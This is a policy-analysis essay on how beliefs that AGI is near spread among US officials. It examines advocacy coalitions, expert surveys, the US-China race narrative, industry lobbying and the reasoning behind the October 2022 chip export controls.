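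People in a subsystem have beliefs at three levels. Deep core beliefs are basic values that apply to every subject. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gave two examples in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026). Some people, he said, assume human nature is "completely material and ultimately programmable", while others think humans are both soul and body. Policy core beliefs are positions on the subsystem as a whole, such as whether government should restrain AI companies. Secondary beliefs concern one part of the subsystem or a technical detail, such as whether app stores should check users' ages.

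An advocacy coalition is a group of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions. Coordination can mean drawing up joint plans or only exchanging information. Researchers usually find one to five coalitions in a subsystem. Weible and Nohrstedt expect allies and opponents in a major controversy to stay much the same for about a decade, so they advise researchers to look at periods of ten years or more. Studies have found both stability and defections.

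Nobody can examine all the evidence, so people use their existing beliefs to decide what to notice and how much to trust it. They also remember losses more than gains. In a bitter dispute, these tendencies can produce the "devil shift", in which people exaggerate their opponents' power and malice.

In a mild example, the AI Now Institute wrote in 2025 that companies building very large models "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away". The same chapter cites a news story in which Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, expected human-level AI in five to ten years. Several companies gave short estimates, but AI Now made them sound shorter than they were.

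Believers in short timelines can filter evidence too. AI Now complains that they excuse the persistent flaws of current models by treating AGI as a wholly new kind of system that won't have them. Someone who counts every impressive model as evidence that AGI is near and dismisses every disappointing one will never find a reason to change their mind.

Policies also have core and secondary aspects, and the framework reserves the term "major change" for a change in the core. There are four routes to it:

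- Something happens outside the subsystem, such as an election or a recession.
- Something happens inside it, such as a serious accident with an AI model. People tend to assign more blame after an inside event than after an outside one.
- Members of a coalition change their beliefs because of evidence or experience.
- Rival coalitions negotiate an agreement. They are most likely to do so when both find the status quo unacceptable and neither has another venue in which it might win.

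None of these is enough alone, because someone has to use the opportunity. The 2024 election was an outside event, and it ended Biden's executive order on AI because the winners wanted the order revoked.

### Whether a timeline belief is core or secondary

Weible and Nohrstedt distinguish policy core from secondary beliefs mainly by scope, not by whether facts could settle them. If everything a person wants from AI policy depends on AGI arriving soon, their belief about when it will arrive is in effect part of their policy core, even though it looks secondary because it is a factual belief that new evidence ought to change.

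Consider four invented people who each see a 60% chance of AGI within three years:

| Person | Other main belief | Policy for the next three years | Policy if AGI were 30 years away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Nobody yet knows how to control AGI | A pause on training larger models | Research, with no pause yet |
| Ben | AI will strengthen China's military | Tighter export controls on chips | Much the same |
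| Carla | AI will cure diseases and make people richer | Faster permits for data centres | The same, with less urgency |
| Dev | Federal rules on technology usually do harm | No federal action | The same |

They all have short timelines but disagree about nearly everything the government might do, so they don't form a coalition. Ben would work more easily with a retired general who wants the same export controls but has never thought about AGI.

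The last column shows roughly how much each person's position depends on the date. Ben, Carla and Dev could accept that AGI was thirty years away and keep most of their goals. Ana would lose her argument for a pause now, and perhaps the organisation she founded to campaign for one. If the framework is right, Ana will resist evidence for the later date most strongly, even though she has the most reason to hope that AGI is that far away. A critic whose whole case is that AGI is a sales pitch could similarly resist evidence that it is close.

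Weible and Nohrstedt expect people to give up secondary beliefs before they admit to weaknesses in their policy core. A particular year for AGI is much easier to give up than the belief that it will come soon. Suppose that in 2026 Ana wants a pause in AI development and gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2029. In 2029 she still wants a pause, but now predicts AGI by 2032. She may have changed the year to protect her case for a pause, but one missed forecast at 60% confidence doesn't show that. It would be more suspicious if she always put AGI three years away, however fast or slowly the technology improved.

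Evidence can sometimes persuade an opposing coalition. Weible and Nohrstedt think this is most likely when conflict is moderate, when the two sides meet in a prestigious forum with professional norms, and when the problem has accepted data and theory. They also expect more learning about natural systems than about social ones, because people react strategically. On this view, AGI timelines are an unpromising subject for this kind of persuasion, since there is no accepted theory of how much improvement AGI requires, and companies may speed up because they think a competitor is close.

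Evidence can affect policy without converting opponents, because it can also persuade "policy brokers", whose main concern is to keep conflict within limits and reach a reasonable solution. A committee chairman who has never campaigned for or against a pause in AI development has little to lose by changing his mind about when AGI will arrive.

### What divides the experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests that experts' views on timing go together with their other beliefs about AI. Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, and found two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and believed people could always switch off a badly behaved system. The other saw future AI as an agent that might escape control. Of all respondents, 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away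 to be worth worrying about", and that view was highly correlated with the others.

Field reported these averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
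| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

People would produce this pattern if they fitted their timelines to the rest of their worldview, but also if they reasoned well from different evidence, since the closer AGI is, the more sense it makes to worry about it. The first statement also combines a date with a priority, so someone who expected AGI in 2060 and was already worried would disagree with it. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and the sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship.

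Industry respondents to Field's survey were the least likely to think that existing methods could produce AGI. The short timelines that company leaders announce are therefore a poor guide to what engineers in general believe, at least at the time of the survey.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) gives more reason to think that evidence could help. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to break down the arguments about AI risk that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and 2026 into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values. They then compared optimists with pessimists to find where their reasoning first diverged.

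The researchers found 7,526 pairs of arguments about existential risk whose conclusions contradicted each other. In an average pair, claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the root disagreements, forecasts 26%, and values only 11%. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

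Disagreements like this can narrow as evidence accumulates, but Koçak and colleagues warn that they may turn into conflicts over identity and values. In the framework's terms, beliefs once held as forecasts would become part of people's policy core.

Podcast guests also have less reason to defend a position than lobbyists do. Speakers often leave their values unstated, and the researchers had to infer 42.5% of the value premises in their data. Cochrane thought the dispute on the American right was about values rather than technology, so opinion may already have hardened more in Washington than on the podcast.

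### Two studies of coalitions in AI policy

Maya Müller-Perron and a co-author applied the framework to American AI policy under Biden in a paper for an August 2025 conference in Bologna. They analysed the beliefs, resources and strategies of two competing coalitions, using some categories chosen in advance and others drawn from the material. The libertarian "innovation regulationists" wanted minimal regulation, while the "ethical regulationists" wanted stricter controls. Müller-Perron and the co-author concluded that the innovation regulationists had kept regulation limited.

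People on the same side of this division can disagree about timelines. A safety advocate who expects AGI in 2028 and a critic who considers AGI a marketing term can both want stricter controls, and two investors can both oppose regulation even if one expects AGI in 2028 and the other thinks AI is ordinary software. The victory of the innovation regulationists is therefore very little evidence of whether officials thought AGI was near. It may not be much evidence of the coalition's skill either, since a deadlocked Congress would have left regulation light anyway.

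In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examined how AI became a partisan subject in the states. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed their survey. They also studied hearings, testimony and votes on AI regulation that three states enacted between 2019 and 2022.

The parties agreed on a good deal at first. Of the legislators who replied, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Similar majorities in both parties considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. They differed more over how to respond, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans supporting formal government regulation. Support for expanding the government's own expertise in AI was also about 31 points lower among Republicans.

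The state cases suggest how a shared concern can become a partisan fight:

| Law | Main issue in the debate | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho 2019, software that assesses defendants before trial | Racial bias at first, then transparency | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, AI in video job interviews | Telling applicants and getting their consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois 2021, amendment to the hiring law | Reporting applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
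| Colorado 2021, AI in insurance pricing | Discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several risks, with six academics testifying in favour | Bipartisan |

In Idaho the sponsor dropped a requirement that the software be free of bias but kept the requirement for public access to its data. The bail industry, which risked losing business to the software, helped to draft the bill. Advocates presented the bill as a matter of how government uses AI rather than of criminal justice. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", in which advocates attach a new subject to whichever older field offers the best chance of success.

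Jacobson and colleagues also suspect that some early agreement was only apparent. Democrats may have accepted a weak rule as a first step, while Republicans may have accepted it to prevent a stronger one.

The study's own cases don't show a steady rise in partisanship. Illinois became more partisan, but Colorado went from a party-line vote in 2021 to a bipartisan one in 2022. For the later period, the study relies on other evidence, including growing partisan gaps in public opinion. It excluded bills that failed, and none of the laws concerned AGI. If the pattern carries over to AGI, though, the politics of short timelines will depend on which older issue advocates attach them to. Republicans may find an AGI forecast more acceptable in a debate about defence than in one about creating a federal regulator.

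### The main groups in 2026

By 2026 the main divisions on AI no longer followed party lines. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Two prominent Republicans, Governor Ron DeSantis and Senator Josh Hawley, objected. Mitchell describes four factions on the right: accelerationists, populists, national security conservatives and a pro-family group. None of the people Mitchell quotes gives a date for AGI.

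**Safety advocates** come closest to making dates part of their case. The safety researchers in Field's survey disagreed most strongly that AGI was too distant to worry about. But even some of the most alarmed advocates don't need a date to make their case. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, analyse a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established group that calls for an international halt or strict limits on AI development. The institute argues that a misaligned superintelligence, one that pursued goals contrary to people's interests, "will be able to destroy us". That argument doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives, although a later date would allow more time to prepare.

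China hawks generally discuss what the United States should deny China, not when AGI will arrive. Hawley told Mitchell that to beat China, "we need to constrain their ability to leverage our own technology". The *America First AI Agenda*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, warns that China could "control the 21st century" if it leads in AI. The institute comes closest to a forecast when it writes that AI "may soon become as critical as electricity" if current trends continue.

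The America First Policy Institute's agenda nevertheless includes measures that somebody with short timelines might want. It proposes a worldwide ban on exports of key chipmaking equipment to China, a programme to track rival countries' AI projects, and legal authorisation and funding for the federal centre that tests models. Two of the institute's AI staff previously worked for RAND and for CSET, the Georgetown centre that supplied several of Biden's advisers, so people from the same institutions have ended up on both sides of the party divide. Their careers don't show what they believe about AGI, and the institute justifies its proposals without referring to AGI.

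**Industry accelerationists** want AI to develop quickly and with few restrictions. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto, which Oldenburg and Papyshev also analyse, that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology". This view about the direction of progress doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. In *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (Mitchell 2026), Nathan Leamer, whose group Build American AI lobbies for a national framework, emphasised innovation, jobs and user safety. A company might well tell investors that AGI is near but talk to Congress about jobs, because a legislator who expected AGI in two years might want more regulation.

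Populist conservatives worry mainly about jobs. Steve Bannon, chief strategist in Trump's first White House, told Mitchell that AI was already "blocking" people in their twenties from careers in administration, management and lower-level technology. Joe Allen, who writes against transhumanism, thought drastic job losses would depend on further progress in AI, and asked readers to "imagine for a moment, the capabilities continue to increase". He expected the public's response to shape AI's effects over "the next 5-10 years", but he was not predicting AGI within that period.

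The last group consists of critics who regard AGI talk as a distraction from present harms. AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because people can use its promised benefits to justify almost any harm today. It cites Eric Schmidt, who dismissed concerns about data centres' effect on the climate by saying that AI had the best chance of solving climate change. AI Now also thinks that warnings about existential risk help AI companies by making their flawed products seem all-powerful. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants communities to be free to refuse harmful systems even when those systems are technically feasible.

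Critics also doubt that AGI is close. In 2025, AI Now cited a survey in which 84% of the AI researchers said that neural networks alone were insufficient to achieve it. AI Now compared the present with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion without achieving the broad advances in AI it sought. It also dismissed leading tests of AI as measuring only a narrow ability to answer closed-ended questions. This was too dismissive even then, as the America First Policy Institute cites a system that generated leukaemia research that year, which experiments then validated.

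The distraction argument doesn't depend on AGI being far off, though. An official could expect AGI in 2028 and still think that Congress was neglecting people whom an algorithm had wrongly denied benefits. Critics who accepted a much earlier date for AGI could keep most of their programme, so for many of them the date is probably a secondary belief.

### Whether stable coalitions exist yet

These groups may be too new to count as coalitions. Pozzi and colleagues, cited by Jacobson and colleagues, found that coalitions on new subjects are "poorly, if at all, differentiated" because many participants haven't yet decided what they want. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, a left-right coalition for antitrust action against large technology companies has already fallen apart in the face of the Trump administration's support for AI.

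Other groups have started bargaining with their opponents. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace differing state AI laws with a single national standard. Accelerationists wanted a light standard, while child-safety groups wanted strong protections. Leamer accepted that protections for children were the only way to win those groups' support for overriding state laws, and called the protections "smart politics". Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, a pro-family group, told Mitchell, "We just have to make deals."

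A deal like this would be consistent with the existence of coalitions. The advocacy coalition framework predicts that people will trade secondary beliefs to protect their policy core, and age checks are a secondary matter for accelerationists. It also predicts that leaders of groups with economic interests will have more freedom to change position than leaders of groups formed around a cause. Child-safety groups that can still win in state legislatures have less need to settle in Washington, which complicates the deal. None of the published terms depended on when AGI would arrive.

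Some participants were also active before the subsystem formed. Safety advocates had begun to organise by the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, and campaigners on exports and child safety brought allies from earlier disputes. The safety advocates have been active for longer than the decade that Weible and Nohrstedt recommend studying, but most of their current opponents became active on AI much later. Researchers won't have ten years of evidence on the contest since ChatGPT until November 2032, and many people with short timelines expect AGI by then.

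## Rivalry with China and industry lobbying

Officials could also have started treating AGI as near without weighing an expert's argument. They may have feared that China was already treating it that way, or they may have kept hearing the idea from companies that found it useful.

Research on policy diffusion, the spread of policies from one government to another, bears on the first explanation. Scholars usually identify four mechanisms. A government can learn from results elsewhere, as when a city bans smoking in restaurants after finding that restaurants in a neighbouring city kept their customers under a similar ban. It can compete, as when a state offers film-makers a tax credit because a neighbour's credit is drawing film crews away. It can imitate a government it admires without much interest in the results. A small town might ban plastic bags because San Francisco did, without checking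 whether the ban there reduced litter. Or it can give in to pressure. In 1984 Congress voted to withhold some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had a minimum age of 21.

### When the thing that spreads is a belief

Officials' beliefs are harder to study than laws, which have a date and a text and have either been passed or not. An official's estimate of the chance of AGI within three years can rise from 5% to 20% without anyone else noticing.

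The mechanisms also work differently. AGI has not arrived anywhere, so officials can't learn from results, only from other people's reasons for expecting it. Pressure works better on words than on beliefs, because the White House can make an agency write AGI into its plans but can't make the staff think AGI is coming. Imitation may be easier with beliefs than with laws, since repeating what impressive people think takes no effort and requires no vote.

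Competition can spread a policy to people who don't share the belief behind it. An official who considers AGI unlikely might still support an AGI programme as insurance, in case China is right. The official could also reasonably expect AGI sooner, because China's spending could bring it forward.

The rivalry with China also differs from states' competition for film crews because officials can react to a belief that the rival doesn't hold, if somebody says that it does, whereas a state loses crews only to tax credits that exist. Knowing whether China was really racing to build AGI therefore helps to explain where American officials got the idea that it was near.

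### The race narrative from 2017 to 2025

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to *New Yorker* reporting that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024, the congressional commission on China asked for an American Manhattan Project.

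As early as 2018, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *An AI race for strategic advantage* examined the danger that an AI race, or even just talk of one, would encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely.

Most of the public talk in these years was about AI in general. Two arguments that technology executives made to Congress, for example, did not rely on any claim about AGI. Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, later told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country that put AI to military use fastest would win.

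Under Biden, some officials began to expect much more from AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire, a former member of the administration, recalls that in 2021 and 2022 officials theorized that the "scaling laws" would hold, meaning that models would keep improving as developers used more computing power. AI might seem only adequate at the time, they thought, but it could be extremely good before long.

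McGuire's account is some of the best evidence that technical arguments had persuaded officials before ChatGPT's release. The reason McGuire gives is about how models improve, and it would have applied even if China had no AI industry. The account also makes it slightly more likely that expectations about advanced AI influenced the October 2022 chip controls. But McGuire was speaking years later, and expecting rapid improvement does not mean expecting AGI by a particular date.

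In January 2025, as Biden's term was ending, Axios reporters quoted by Transformer wrote that every background conversation with his senior team came back to China.

The Trump administration continued to describe AI as a race with China but was divided over AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant the world would run on American technology rather than China's. Democrats used the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

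Krishnan, one of the administration's main AI advisers, thought that talk of imminent AGI did harm. That is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the rivalry explanation. If fear of China were enough to make officials expect AGI soon, an administration that talked constantly about the race should have had very few sceptics.

### Whether China is racing to build AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge and co-wrote the 2018 paper, has become the most prominent critic of the race narrative. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and three co-authors have also traced how technology companies used the story to argue for export controls, military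 partnerships and lighter regulation. Transformer's history draws on that work.

In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and independent researcher Kristy Loke write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. These advisers see current methods as a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is between American companies.

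Chinese government plans mostly support this. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney describes the "AI Plus" plan as a roadmap for adopting AI across the economy, industry and society. The plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan of March 2026 does, but says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. Transformer also reports that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a large state AGI project of the kind Americans imagine would require.

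Published plans can't settle whether China is racing to build AGI, because a government that wanted to win such a race would have good reasons not to announce it. Rendall and colleagues say only that China doesn't seem to be racing "at any rate in public".

*Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), by Hannas, Chang and Chou of CSET, makes the strongest case for the opposite view. It argues from Chinese-language sources that AGI is a national goal which China is pursuing in ways Americans tend to overlook. In May 2021 a state research institute, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI". A Peking University institute in the same zone is building a "social simulator", in which large numbers of AI agents interact in a model of a society. The scientist behind it, Zhu Songchun, thinks AI must learn by acting in an environment before it can become truly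 general. In January 2025 China's main science funding body included such simulations in its guide for AGI research.

If they are right, the lack of one giant computing project is weaker evidence than it seems that China isn't pursuing AGI. A country relying on better algorithms, or on AI that learns from its surroundings, wouldn't need to gather its chips in one place. American officials who looked only for a Chinese equivalent of OpenAI could miss such an effort.

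Part of the disagreement is about translation. Transformer points out that the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so a "general AI platform" for a city's factories could be just software with many uses. Zhu clearly means something more ambitious. But a state can want AGI without expecting it soon, and can fund several routes to it for decades.

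Both sides could therefore be right about China's aims while American officials were wrong about its timelines. There is good evidence that Chinese institutes want AGI, but much less that Chinese leaders expected it within a few years or spent money as if they did. Ó hÉigeartaigh favours cooperation with China, and Transformer's main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, so neither is neutral, but that doesn't change the wording of the plans.

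American officials heard about Beijing's supposed AGI timelines mostly from other Americans, so they probably did not get their own short timelines from Beijing. That makes this an odd case of diffusion. The rivalry was real, and Kalish may well be right that it pushed safety experts aside, but someone in the United States had to tell officials that the rivalry was about AGI.

The belief could also spread from the United States to China. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold. China would then be responding to something the United States had actually done, much as in competition over tax credits.

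### What companies gain

AI companies have cited competition with China to argue for many policies. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in early 2025. According to Just Security, which compared the submissions, OpenAI called the right to train on copyrighted material a "matter of national security", arguing that Chinese competitors had unrestricted access to it. OpenAI and Google both wanted federal law to override state AI rules. Anthropic asked for 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027.

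Some of these requests are more persuasive if AGI is close. An official who expects it in 2027 rather than 2045 has to find the electricity now instead of building power stations at the usual pace. The argument about state laws relies only on competition with a rival, so it applies even if AGI is far off. On a website funded with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opponents of California's SB 1047 warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Advertisements for a moratorium on state AI laws also appealed to competition with China, and none of the lines Lawfare quotes from them mentions AGI.

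Edelman, a speaker in a Brookings discussion, doubted that the race with China drives most American policy and thought people invoke it too often because it is simple. If so, companies and officials often cite China to justify what they already wanted.

### Seventeen interviews on industry influence

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked whether AI companies had captured American AI policy. They defined regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms, so neither lobbying nor a bad policy is enough on its own to count as capture.

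In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei, then a fellow at RAND, held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees included a congressional staffer and a former one, academics, think tank researchers and grantmakers, and a few worked in Europe. Wei did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed the interviewees a list of possible channels of influence and asked which were most relevant to AI policy. They most often named these:

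| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers through money or computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only what helps | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to executives' expertise or fame | 7 |
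| Media capture | Influencing officials through the press | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about their influence. More of them feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none than feared it would lead to strict rules that kept out competitors. Wei and colleagues also cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

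The table gives the number of interviews in which each channel came up, not how well the channel worked, and the list probably prompted some of the answers. Capture is also hard to diagnose when people disagree about the public interest, and the interviewees suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation.

The study did not ask when officials expected AGI. Convincing every senator that AGI was two years away could be a step towards capture, most likely through agenda-setting or status, but it would not be capture by itself, because a belief isn't a policy outcome. Several interviewees had seen companies use these channels to calm officials instead. Company representatives regularly told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race". One interviewee described companies promoting "the builders", who supposedly understood AI too well to be afraid of it. In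 early 2024, these interviewees mostly noticed companies arguing against rules, which doesn't require anyone to believe that AGI is near.

### Companies with opposite interests

Not every AI company gains from the belief that AGI is near, which makes commercial interest a weaker explanation for that belief in government. Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips used for AI, stands to lose because the belief strengthens the case for keeping those chips out of China. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided". When the government required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, the company took a multibillion-dollar charge on unsold stock, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed stronger controls, while Anthropic has asked for tighter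 ones.

Nvidia's side has won some important arguments. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the government stopped presuming it would refuse exports of the more powerful H200 chip to China and began reviewing them case by case. Rendall and colleagues take sales of this chip as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. Sacks's answer was that Chinese AI running on American chips is better than China learning to make its own. That position is sensible for someone who expects a long commercial contest, but much riskier for someone who expects AGI in two years.

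Company interests plausibly explain why officials heard both that AGI was near and that it wasn't. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and gains if officials think AGI is near, while Nvidia sells to China and gains if they don't. These interests don't explain why McGuire's colleagues believed one view and Krishnan the other, unless officials listened to the companies closest to them. That may be partly true of Krishnan, who had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, but it is harder to argue for officials who came from universities and non-profits.

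### Telling persuasion, rivalry and interest apart

All three can influence the same official. An official who finds the scaling argument convincing, fears China and often meets executives would be hard to classify, and might not know which mattered most. But the explanations predict different reactions when circumstances change:

| If this happened | Persuasion predicts | Rivalry predicts | Interest predicts |
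| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable intelligence showed that China had no AGI programme | Much the same date for AGI | Less urgency, perhaps a later date | No change while companies kept lobbying |
| AI progress stalled for two years | A later date | Little change while China kept spending | Little change until companies changed their message |
| A company began to gain from longer timelines | No change | No change | Officials close to it expect AGI later |
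| An official left for a job unrelated to AI or China | Keeps the belief | Belief weakens as China matters less to the job | Belief weakens as contact with companies ends |

The evidence so far points to different explanations for different people. Persuasion fits McGuire's account of the scaling laws and Ben Buchanan's warnings after he left the White House, though Buchanan also had the chip controls to defend. Rivalry fits Michael Kuiken's case for an AGI programme, which rested on competition with China and on moving first. The signs of commercial interest are clearest in the fights over state laws and copyright, where companies could make their case without mentioning when AGI would arrive.

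A survey of officials could test these explanations better than these individual cases can. If rivalry is the main cause, officials who work on China should expect AGI sooner than those who test AI models, whereas the reverse should be true if the main cause is persuasion. To test the role of company interests, researchers would need to know which companies each official met and what those companies wanted, and to ask when the official expected AGI both before and after the meetings.

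## Which account best fits the timing

Without a survey like that, the best evidence for choosing between the accounts is the order of events. The government restricted China's access to chips in October 2022, and Congress and the White House took up AI seriously in 2023. By March 2025 a former White House adviser was telling people to prepare for something like AGI within a few years. A good account should explain why these events happened when they did, rather than three years earlier or later.

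### Process tracing and the order of events

Political scientists use process tracing for questions like this. They follow a single case step by step, work out what should happen at each step under each explanation, and check whether it did.

A hoop test is a test that an explanation must pass. For example, a detective can rule out a suspect who was in another country on the night of a shooting, but being in town proves little because thousands of other people were there too. A "smoking gun" is evidence that strongly favours one explanation. Not finding it weakens that explanation less than failing a hoop test would, since people who shoot someone usually get rid of the gun.

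The claim that experts from Georgetown's CSET brought about the chip controls can be true only if they were in government before the plan existed, which makes that condition a hoop test. A 2021 White House memo that justified the controls by predicting when AGI would arrive would be a smoking gun for the claim that short timelines motivated them.

The accounts predict different sequences:

- If expert communities were responsible, people who held the belief should have been in post, or advising officials, before officials changed their minds.
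- Policy entrepreneurs should have been promoting their proposals before the window opened.
- For a policy window, a sudden event should come shortly before attention rises.
- Advocacy coalitions should gain or lose ground after an outside shock or a change of government.
- If rivalry was the cause, alarm about China should have risen first and talk of AGI later.

Some of these predictions are much easier to satisfy than others. Washington always has experts in government posts, advocates with proposals and, since about 2017, plenty of alarm about China. The prediction from Kingdon's framework is harder to satisfy because it requires a particular kind of event within a particular few months.

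### The explanation from AI progress

A simpler explanation is that officials changed their minds because AI systems improved and forecasters began to expect AGI sooner. If so, beliefs should change after technical advances, even among people who had never met an advocate.

They certainly had progress to notice. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have produced good forecasts.

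Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, also checked his own forecasts against results. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of his panel, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey that he cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

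These results are a reason not to explain the belief only by who promoted it. We tend to explain beliefs we think false by their backers and beliefs we think true by the evidence, so someone writing this history in 2023 could easily have treated short timelines as a fashion backed by a rich foundation. The foundation's support was real, but the people who expected fast progress turned out to be closer to the truth than the cautious majority. Some officials may simply have heard a good argument. If so, the money and staff placements help explain who heard it early, but not why it persuaded them.

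Todd's scoring can't show that this is what happened. Most of the progress he scored came after the belief had reached Washington, and a benchmark result from 2026 could not have persuaded anyone in 2022. The forecasts he scored were also about test scores and revenue, not AGI.

It also wasn't obvious in 2022 whose forecasts officials should trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers predictions made by 169 people between June and October of that year, just before the chip controls. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so this result is not specific to AI experts.

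### What the 2022 chip controls rested on

The chip controls matter a great deal because they came a month before ChatGPT. If officials imposed them because they expected AGI, that expectation was shaping policy before most officials had paid any attention to AI. But the controls are almost no evidence of the belief's influence if they were only a response to China's military use of computers.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (2026) describes the sequence in detail, drawing on interviews with former officials. By the summer of 2021, the technology staff of the National Security Council (NSC) had set out their approach in an internal paper, which a committee of the most senior national security officials approved. A first plan for the controls was ready by late 2021, but agencies argued about it for most of a year. Treasury officials thought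 China would catch up anyway and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology. Chipmakers lobbied hard against the plan. In August 2022, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan and China responded with a show of military force, a reaction that one official said "enabled us to pull the trigger".

The published reasons for the chip controls were military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), cited China's work on nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare and surveillance. It mentioned AI mostly as a way to speed up military decisions and logistics or to watch people. In a briefing on the rule, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), the responsible Commerce official used China's AI efforts as a clear illustration of the concern. But when asked how the department had defined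 AI, Kendler answered that the controls depended on the chips' technical parameters and were "not tied to a definition of Artificial Intelligence".

The rule's parameters don't settle what motivated it either. It covered chips that were very fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Fast connections matter when thousands of chips work on one job, which is how developers train large AI models and how weapons laboratories run large simulations.

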